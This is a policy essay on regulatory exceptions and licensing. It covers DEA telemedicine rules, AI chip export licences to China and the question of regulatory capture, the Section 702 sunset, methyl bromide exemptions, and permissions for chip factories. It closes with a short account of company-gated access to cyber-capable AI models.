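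The suspension made the firm's conduct possible, but that conduct is weak evidence for the in-person rule, since the Florida pill mills saw their customers face to face. A doctor willing to sell prescriptions can arrange one short visit, which can be a serious obstacle for an honest patient in a remote county. Supervising the companies would address the problem more directly, and the DEA proposed to do this by requiring online platforms to register. The final rule dropped that requirement, along with a proposed cap that would have allowed no more than half of a doctor's Schedule II prescriptions to be remote. Pharmacies don't have to report data on these prescriptions until 2028, and prescribers not until 2032. The resulting licence burdens individual doctors but will give the DEA little information about diversion for the first year or more.

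An authority should open the licence route on the day its ban takes effect, because otherwise people come to rely on unlicensed use that the authority is later unwilling to stop. It should have short deadlines for deciding applications, and low-risk activities should go ahead automatically if it does not object in time. No single supplier should control what licence holders need, and licence conditions should be no stricter than those for more dangerous activities. If an emergency forces the authority to suspend the ban, it should register everyone who relies on the suspension so that it can later move them to ordinary licences.

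## Protecting the licensing office from pressure: AI chip exports

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has far more influence in Washington than the scientists and patients whom the DEA kept waiting. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the company could sell China a chip that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export licensing office, would normally have refused to license. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied hard for the sale. Many critics see the decision as regulatory capture, while the administration presents it as better policy.

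### What would prove capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Firms have good reason to lobby because a few of them gain a lot, as with waivers, while everyone else shares the cost.

Nearly every rule helps some firm, so this reasoning makes capture easy to allege and hard to disprove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard. Anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute with evidence. They must then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted. They must also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused at least part of it.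 Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the regulation is still worth having.

The same decisions can have two other causes. A president may order the office to grant licences for reasons of his own, such as a trade deal, or officials may come to believe that an exception serves the public, perhaps because a firm made a good argument.

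One way to tell these apart is to compare decisions that help the firm with decisions that hurt it. Officials who simply follow the president should carry out his orders about equally fast in both cases. Captured officials will hurry the helpful decisions and delay the harmful ones. Officials who have sincerely changed their minds should be able to give reasons that others can check, and should change their minds again if the facts turn out differently.

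### How the bureau decides a licence

An exporter first looks up the product on the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods by their technical features, and then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the export needs a licence and no blanket permission covers it, the exporter applies for one, naming the product, the quantity and everyone involved in the sale.

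The regulations also set the standard officials use to review applications. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh an application without a starting preference. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives strong reasons to approve. The bureau can therefore open a market by changing a few words of review policy, without taking anything off the list.

A 1995 executive order sets out the review. The bureau has nine days to send an application to the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have thirty days to respond. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce official, decides after hearing the others. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president.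 The panel and the board decide by majority vote.

These appeals are a real check on Commerce, which has a duty to promote trade, because three departments without that duty can outvote it. But a Pentagon analyst who thinks a licence is dangerous needs a senior official willing to appeal within five days. Exporters can appeal a refusal, but nobody outside the government can appeal an approval. The 2018 export control law also exempts the bureau's rules from public comment and from most court review.

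### What the approval rate hides

The bureau handled around 40,000 applications a year in the early 2020s. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the bureau had approved 94%, or 2,652, of the applications to export technology to China in 2020. This rate left out applications that the bureau had returned without action. Officials return an application if it is incomplete or if the sale needs no licence, and exporters who expect a refusal may withdraw their application. Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, later told Congress that officials had denied or returned more than a quarter of the applications for China in 2022.

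As with the FISA court, the rate depends on which applications are counted. Every version leaves out trade that needs no licence, which made up more than 99% of American exports to China by value in 2020.

Exporters also tend not to apply if they expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened the way for Nvidia's sales. The bureau estimated that replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review would bring in 100 more applications a year.

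### Redesigned chips, 2022 to 2025

| Date | What the US government did | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for chips that both compute fast and exchange data fast with other chips | Sold the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban | Sold the H20, with a much slower processor |
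| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Wrote off $4.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | Promised H20 licences and asked for 15% of the revenue | Agreed |
| December 2025 | Announced H200 sales in return for 25% | Applied for licences |
| January 2026 | Replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Shipped small numbers from the summer |
| November 2026 | Barred advanced chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely | Stopped selling the H200 to China |

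Developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, so the 2022 rule restricted chips based on the speed of their links as well as the speed of the processor. Nvidia cut the link speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its computing speed the same, and sold it in China as the A800. In 2023 the bureau switched to a score for processing performance and set the main threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,400, but its memory was faster than that of the banned H100, and memory speed matters a great deal for running a finished model.

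Police and judges found it hard to stretch the thirty-day limit on wiretaps, but a chip company can legally get around a numerical limit by designing a product that falls just under it. The bureau took a year to restrict the A800, a chip designed this way. Sellers of synthetic drugs got around the drug schedules in a similar way.

The H20 decisions of 2025 are harder to explain as a response to evidence. In April the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and in July it promised to grant the licences. Public knowledge of the H20's risks had not changed in those three months. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese magnets. He also argued the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of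 its revenue from these sales, and said he had first asked for 20%.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation to put the payment into law. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20 chips in the next quarter, because Chinese regulators questioned it about alleged security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it.

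### The January 2026 rule

The H200's processing score is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's, although the chip is a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, and the bureau issued its rule five weeks later. The bureau now reviews applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and stays under a limit on memory speed, and if the exporter certifies several things.

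| Subject | What the exporter must certify or arrange | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American supply | Exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers | Protects buyers in the United States but does not make the chip less dangerous |
| Volume | Shipments to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the same product's shipments to American customers | The limit rises with American sales |
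| Military use | The sale breaks no existing ban on military buyers or uses | The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is not an export ban |
| Customer checks | The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and block unauthorized remote users | The buyer does the screening |
| Remote users | The exporter lists remote users with ties to China or seven other places | Users can change after the sale |
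| Testing | An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States | Confirms the chip's speed but not its use |

Nvidia may ship China up to half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers. If American sales rise from two million to three million, the limit for China rises from one million to one and a half million. The bureau explained the conditions partly as a way to keep China's computing capability below America's, and the ratio roughly does that. But the limit applies to each product separately, so a company with two eligible chips has two allowances. As with the opioid quotas, the limit also depends on the industry's own sales.

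The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China from a third country, and to Chinese companies' facilities abroad. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip flown straight from there to China would normally get no licence, so it has to enter the United States first for testing. A laboratory in Taiwan could presumably measure a chip's speed just as well. The day after the bureau announced the rule, Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of a small group of advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for uses such as American data centers. The government could therefore collect its share as a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) likewise describes the detour through the United States as a way to collect the tariff.

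### Licences, shipments and Beijing

The law keeps licence records confidential, but the department must give them to the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee on request. Congressman Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren made such a request about the planned chip sales, and Meeks's office published it. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made licence records public. The committee called this the most detailed disclosure in the law's history (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

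By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD across 21 applications, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, so the bureau had approved about 26% of the chips requested, a share that can't be calculated from the number of applications alone. If the companies had shipped every approved chip, the 50% limit would have required American sales of about 1.76 million.

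The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four buyers account for about 31% of the total, and the Pentagon has identified all of them as having ties to the Chinese military. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after the bureau had granted their licences, so the bureau was not ignoring a warning in every case. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible fronts for chip smuggling in its sales to China.

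Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The main obstacle was that China had begun to require its own case-by-case import licences. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that a limited number had got through and that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The American rule presumes denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, but American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. Hong Kong was therefore one of the few places that satisfied both governments, and by November H200s were piling up there.

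Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report. At $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips, or about 11% of the number approved by May. On November 17 the company said it had stopped these sales. Huang had resigned earlier that month amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

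### The case for selling and the case against

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that controls should change with technology and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang and Lutnick have argued more specifically that if Chinese companies can buy a good but slightly old American chip, they have less reason to buy Chinese ones, so Chinese chipmakers earn less and improve more slowly. They add that Chinese programmers keep writing software for Nvidia's products, and that Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply.

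Critics answer that Chinese AI developers' greatest shortage is computing power, and that the Chinese military can use what civilian companies build. At a House hearing in January, Mast said that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The expert witnesses also warned that more access to the chips could speed up China's military and AI programs.

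Events since then have weakened the first argument. Beijing refused most H200 deliveries, and China cannot become dependent on chips that its government keeps out. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry. Supporters can reply that the bans of 2022 and 2023 made Beijing this cautious, which is plausible but can no longer be tested.

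The critics' claim that Chinese developers need American chips has held up better. Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China. Customers could buy an equally good foreign product by the time officials relaxed the encryption rules, but Chinese developers who go to this much trouble to use Nvidia's best chips probably have no equal substitute. Their access to Blackwell chips also weakens the case against selling the H200 to China, because a developer who can use Blackwell chips abroad gains less from older ones at home.

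### Applying the test for capture

Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on which of these arguments is right. The 2022 controls were meant to deny China advanced computing power with military uses, and the H200 rule is a clear retreat from that purpose. The rule contains almost no argument for a different purpose. It states that the change is necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, but does not explain how selling the chips to China would do that.

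Export policy moved toward what Nvidia wanted, and the company worked to bring that about. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against an earlier bill of his. It is less certain that the lobbying caused the change, because Trump also wanted revenue and a trade truce with China and might have allowed the sales for those reasons alone.

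The best evidence of capture is that Commerce moved faster to allow chip sales than to restrict them. The bureau had a rule ready five weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. Trump also approved action in May, August and again on November 5 against companies suspected of diverting chips to China, but Commerce did not act, according to Caputo and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Their sources said that Lutnick and Kessler had resisted pressure from the Treasury secretary and other officials. On November 5, with the rest of the group and Elon Musk in favor, Trump told them to go ahead, and Lutnick offered to come back with options. The rule against remote access came out on November 16, five days after this account appeared.

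Political direction alone would not produce this pattern. But Lutnick had another motive, since he reportedly warned Trump that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. The account also comes from six unnamed people, at least some of whom were on the other side of the dispute. Commerce denies that the Treasury secretary confronted Lutnick.

There is also some evidence that the bureau's leaders overrode its reviewers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), two people said that Kessler had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. The 1995 order lets Commerce overrule the other departments at the first stage, so this would not necessarily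 break the rules. It would matter more if the other departments had been discouraged from appealing.

Several facts suggest that the government has resisted pressure from chip companies. The bureau decided against Nvidia in 2022 and 2023, and the government did so again in April 2025, costing the company billions of dollars. The government approved only about a quarter of the chips Nvidia and AMD asked for. The bureau's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the January rule had added significant security requirements, and Nvidia said the review took more than half a year. In 2025 the bureau also withdrew permissions for foreign-owned chip factories in China.

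On balance, the record fits weak capture of the Commerce Department's political leaders since mid-2025, mixed with presidential direction. It does not fit capture of the licensing staff, who by these accounts were under pressure themselves. The conclusion would be much firmer if Commerce had published the other departments' recommendations, because anyone could then count how often it had overruled them.

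### When the state earns money from each exception

Agencies often charge applicants. A company that wants to add a crop to a pesticide's registration pays the EPA a fee that covers part of the cost of review, whatever the agency decides. But the government collects a 15% share or a 25% tariff only if it approves the export.

At $25,000 a chip, the 879,868 approved chips would be worth about $22 billion, and a 25% tariff would raise $5.5 billion. Approving all 3.4 million would raise about $21 billion, so refusing the rest costs the Treasury nearly $16 billion. A budget official can calculate that loss, but the harm avoided by refusing is uncertain, secret and years away. The gains from approval were also easier to calculate than the harm in the EPA's yearly decisions about peanut growers' fungicide, but the government did not share in those gains.

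The money goes to the general budget, so the bureau's staff gain nothing from an approval. The pressure comes from the president, who can announce the revenue and can also settle any dispute between departments. Nvidia can also present a request for a larger allowance as an offer of revenue for the government.

A charge can make sense where it compensates for harm or discourages some of it, and a tax on polluters does both. The chip tariff may discourage some purchases by raising the price, but paying it does not make a chip less useful to a military laboratory. The tariff also makes it harder to persuade allies. The United States asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China for security, and their companies can point out that Nvidia was able to pay for an exception. The strongest defense of the tariff is that it is public and the public gets part of the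 profit, whereas the public usually gets nothing from exceptions won by lobbying.

### Congress's answer

In December 2025, Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which is modeled on how Congress oversees arms sales. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would require the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries if the chips are at least as capable as the H20, and would give lawmakers 30 days to respond. Mast's committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call (2026). ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the president in dealing with China.

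Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that by July members of Congress were moving to add this bill and two others to the annual defense bill, and that Beijing denounced the measures. On December 3, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed. Faisal reports that the package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad, and restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said in November that no further restrictions on the older chips were needed. Congress has not yet passed the package.

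A 30-day window would let outsiders object before a shipment, whereas Mast's disclosure came six months after the last licence it covered. But lawmakers would probably need a veto-proof majority to stop a sale that the president wants. An administration can also skip such a window by declaring an emergency, as happened with arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2019. The ban on Blackwell sales is a stronger protection because the bureau has no power to license them, so lobbying it for a licence is pointless.

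The evidence supports placing the licensing office outside any department whose job is to promote the licensed trade. Other reviewers should be able to appeal an approval easily, and the office should send the legislature its written reasons whenever it overrules them. It should publish the quantity and recipient of each licence soon after granting it. Orders to tighten a control should carry the same deadlines as orders to loosen one. The government may charge for reviewing an application, but it should not earn more by approving it. For the most dangerous items, the legislature should require by law that the office refuse a licence.

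## Ending exceptions: expiry, renewal and withdrawal

Congress can forbid a licence before anyone holds one, as it may soon do with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Ending an exception that people already use is harder. Some exceptions expire on a fixed date, some shrink under a limit that is reset each year, and some continue until the authority withdraws them.

### Section 702: expiry by date

Section 702 lets the US government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a court order for each target. Since 2008 it has had a sunset, a date on which the power ends unless Congress renews it.

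| Renewed | Until | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Only the date |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | Agencies needed court-approved rules for searching the messages, and the FBI needed a court order to read the results in some ordinary criminal cases |
| December 2023 | April 2024 | Only the date |
| April 2024 | April 2026 | Stricter rules for FBI searches about Americans, but more companies had to help and the drug trade became a purpose |

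The FBI never obtained any of the court orders that the 2018 law called for, and Congress replaced that requirement in 2024. Critics wanted a warrant for every search about an American, but an amendment to require this failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie.

The same dispute returned in 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), one bill would have extended the law unchanged, while another would have added a warrant requirement and reduced the range of companies that must help. Congress postponed the expiry date for short periods instead of choosing. In Guariglia's *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that Congress should let the law lapse rather than renew it without a warrant requirement.

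President Trump then picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. After that, Democrats opposed any extension, as CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported on the law's last day. The law expired on June 12, 2026. The warrant dispute had kept Congress from agreeing on a long renewal, and the appointment seems to have lost the program the votes for another short one.

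Surveillance continued because a transition clause keeps any order, authorization or directive in force until its own expiry date. In March the FISA court had approved the program for a year, so collection can run until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. Companies must still hand over messages, the law still protects them from lawsuits for doing so, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. The court took the same view in 2008, when the temporary surveillance law of 2007 expired.

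The clause has a sound purpose, since an abrupt stop could cut off an urgent investigation and leave companies unsure what to do. But the government can also time its yearly approval to prolong collection. If the court had approved the program on June 11, collection could have continued until June 2027. Analysts can apparently keep adding targets during that time, because the court approves categories of information, not a list of people. A clause that protected only existing targets would have avoided the abrupt stop while still preventing analysts from adding new targets after the lapse.

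An exception that ends in one law can reappear under another. If Congress does nothing by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. To prepare for this, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration in June to find other ways to watch the targets it would lose and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing the surveillance.

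### Did the deadline force a decision?

The end date gave critics some bargaining power. The government needed a renewal in 2018 and 2024, and both times Congress added new limits on searches to the law. Without it, Congress would have had much less reason to reopen the subject. But Congress has never settled the warrant question, and in June it let the law lapse largely because of an appointment.

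The lapse also changed little in practice, which reduced the pressure on both sides. In November the Attorney General and the government's two top intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the law and warned that delay would endanger American lives. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, planned to attach the renewal to the yearly defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Congress had renewed the law this way in December 2023. More than 25 civil society groups objected that the plan would avoid a proper debate and a separate vote.

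Since collection can continue until March, the intelligence agencies do not need a law in December. Supporters are hurrying mainly because Democrats take control of both houses in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports the program but told The Hill that "a very different 702" would pass next year. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, believes that both parties now have many supporters of reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether the defense bill would include the renewal (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*), and the law was still not in force in early December.

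The public also lacks the court's March ruling, which would help it judge. In the spring the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the ruling within 15 days, but it remains secret.

### Methyl bromide: an exception that shrank

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Growers injected it into soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and millers and shippers used it on buildings and cargo. It also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it in 2005 and developing countries in 2015, but the treaty allows yearly exemptions for "critical uses".

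In 1997, the countries in the treaty agreed on a test for critical uses. A use is critical only if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and the user has no feasible substitute that is acceptable for health and the environment. The country must also have done what it can to reduce use and emissions, and the gas must not be available from existing stocks. Finally, the country must show that it is trying to develop substitutes and get them approved, and a developed country must have a research program.

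Each request goes through three stages:

1. A government nominates a use, such as strawberry nurseries, and states how many tonnes it needs for a particular year.
2. A technical committee checks the request against the test. In 2024 it had 18 specialists from 15 countries, who had to disclose their interests. The committee can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information.
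3. All the countries in the treaty decide together at their yearly meeting.

A government that receives an exemption must report how much gas it acquired, used and had left. It must also file a plan for ending the use, and the plan should avoid any increase in use except in unforeseen circumstances. The nominating government, not the committee, judges market disruption.

The figures below come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), to which the committee belongs.

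| Year | Tonnes exempted, United States | Tonnes exempted, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 5,356 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 442 | 484 |
| 2017 | 0 | 290 |
| 2020 | 0 | 89 |
| 2023 | 0 | 53 |
| 2024 | 0 | 4 |

The American exemption for methyl bromide in 2005 equaled about 37% of the country's 1991 baseline consumption, according to *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. The last request from any country came in 2025, and TEAP (2026) considers the phase-out of these uses complete.

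### Why it shrank

The most important condition was that substitutes existed. Growers could turn to other fumigants, steam, grafted plants or growing without soil, and the treaty's fund helped developing countries switch. But substitutes rarely suit everyone, and established users have little reason to look for them.

The outside review did not cut the requests much. Between 2005 and 2017 the United States asked for 47,556 tonnes and received 41,902, or 88%. Most of the decline came from the government asking for less each year, from 10,754 tonnes for 2005 to 442 for 2014. The approval rate does not show this decline, and would not at the FISA court either, but here the published quantities do.

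Several features of the process probably encouraged smaller requests. The committee used the last approved amount as its baseline, so a government that wanted more had to explain why. The government also had to justify rejecting each substitute to specialists who knew which ones worked for the same crop elsewhere. Other governments, whose growers had already given up the gas, could see the tonnage. U.S. peanut growers also had to apply for their fungicide every year, but the EPA never required them to request less.

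Exemptions can be slow to end, as the last user's case shows. A strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada had an exemption for 5.3 tonnes of methyl bromide a year from 2015 to 2020. The province did not allow the main chemical substitutes because it feared they would contaminate its groundwater. The committee pointed out that the province already accepted one of them, chloropicrin, when growers mixed it with methyl bromide, and that surveys had not found it in the groundwater. Meanwhile, the grower moved part of its production into soilless greenhouses. It requested 2.85 tonnes for 2025, 26% less than the year before.

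The rule on stocks did little to restrict new production. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole American exemption for 2005, yet the United States produced or imported another 7,613 tonnes for exempted uses that year. The committee correctly explains that private owners hold the stocks and may not make them available.

### What escaped the limit

The treaty also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests on traded goods such as logs and fruit. Governments do not have to request this exemption or show that they have looked for substitutes. TEAP reports that companies produced 8,935 tonnes for these uses in 2024, up from 8,026 the year before, and that consumption has fallen by only about 20% over the past few years. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

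Part of the difference is justified, because an invasive beetle can do permanent damage and an exporter has to use whatever treatment the importing country demands. But New Zealand cut its use of methyl bromide from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, helped by stricter limits on the gas in the air. Exporters captured the gas after use, switched to another fumigant or stripped the bark from logs. They also moved some of the fumigation to India, so the true reduction was smaller. TEAP finds that substitutes for many pre-shipment treatments are at least as effective as methyl bromide. This suggests that the use has continued partly because there is no yearly test, and not only because substitutes are lacking.

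A permanent exemption also attracts uses from the limited one. Only the United States classes soil treatment in plant nurseries as quarantine. In 2009 this covered up to 1,476 tonnes, about a third as much as the country's critical-use exemption. Other governments applied the yearly test to the same use and ended it. TEAP suspects that some users are drawing on unreported stocks. If so, the published totals overstate the success. American quarantine users may soon have less choice, because the only American producer plans to stop production at the end of 2026.

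### Chip factories in China: withdrawal

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, own factories in China that depend on American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of this equipment in 2022, it exempted them. In 2023 it gave them validated end-user status, a permission that needed no renewal and let suppliers ship most American equipment to the named factories without a licence.

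In August 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, withdrew the permission. Its two-page notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), needed no public comment and took effect on December 31. The bureau's announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025), called the permission a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, since no factory owned by an American company had it. But the announcement promised licences to keep the existing factories running, and ruled out only licences to expand or upgrade them.

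A day before the deadline, Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had received one-year licences for 2026, which limit quantities (The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*). *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (Cao, 2025) reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had received a licence for its Nanjing factory that covers all its suppliers. The bureau had expected the change to bring 1,000 more applications a year, but a licence that covers every supplier should keep the number much lower.

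The bureau could end the permission with a short notice, but stopping the activity it covered would have been difficult. The companies had built or bought their factories before the restrictions took effect, and they sell memory chips worldwide. SK Hynix, for example, had agreed in 2020 to buy its Dalian factory from Intel for $9 billion. Cutting off the equipment would mainly have hurt companies from an allied country.

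SK Hynix and the US government now depend on each other. SK Hynix wants licences for more equipment in Dalian, and it argues that the income would help pay for chip factories in New York worth about $45 billion. Its American subsidiary has met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August, according to *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, seemed eager to find a solution at first, but in late October Kessler still opposed any expansion. The department has neither approved nor formally refused the request. It is also negotiating the Dalian factory's 2027 licence with SK Hynix.

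Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it needs. This is a fair objection to sudden changes, since a factory takes years to pay for itself and a licence lasts one year. Uncertainty may also speed up the spending that the government wants to limit. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported that in August both companies were increasing their spending on equipment in China through 2027, while their access to Western tools was becoming less predictable.

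Even so, the bureau is in a stronger position than before. It can now see how much equipment each factory wants, and it can refuse an upgrade by doing nothing. Under the old permission, it would have had to notice the upgrade and then act to stop it.

### Who has to do the work

| Exception | Who must act to keep it | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | Congress | The law lapses, but surveillance can continue for up to a year |
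| Methyl bromide, critical uses | The user's government, then all the countries in the treaty | The exemption ends that year |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Nobody | Use continues |
| Chip factories until 2025 | Nobody | Shipments continue |
| Chip factories since 2026 | The factory's owner, then the bureau | Shipments stop at the end of the year |

The rules for critical uses demanded the most from the people who wanted the exception, who had to show each year that they still needed the gas and had tried to manage without it. A sunset is less demanding. The intelligence agencies have to persuade Congress to renew Section 702, but the law never required them to show that they needed 349,823 targets or had looked for less intrusive methods. The yearly chip licences put the burden on the factories' owners but do not require them to reduce their dependence on American equipment.

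Frequent renewal can overload reviewers. If an office oversees 200 exceptions, can study 40 properly in a year, and every exception expires yearly, it will approve most renewal requests unread. With five-year terms, it can study each one. The methyl bromide committee could manage yearly reviews partly because governments grouped thousands of growers into just over 140 requests for 2005, and the number of requests then fell.

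The evidence supports giving every exception an end date and requiring holders who want to renew to prove that they still need it and have made a real search for substitutes. Each renewal should normally allow less than the last, and outside experts should review it and publish the quantities. An authority should not leave a similar use permanently exempt, because users will switch to it. When an exception lapses, new uses should stop at once and existing ones should end on a fixed schedule. An authority should decide how an exception will end before granting it, because people will soon build businesses that depend on it.

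## Where AI is already restricted this way

Most restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities date from 2026, and those in daily use are company rules, not laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have built AI models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They block this work for ordinary customers and allow it for customers they have vetted. The European Union has a legal ban with licensed exceptions, but it covers police use of facial recognition. The United States has no licensing system for AI models, although an export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for almost three weeks.

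### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could have found them too. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to a group of large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them. It later gave access to about 150 more organizations.

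In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that it blocked some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards act as the ban and access to Mythos as the licence.

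The ban has to cover cheaper models too. On a test of finding known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Since October 6, a single program has covered Mythos and the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. It has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
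|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorized attacks that test a system's defenses | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
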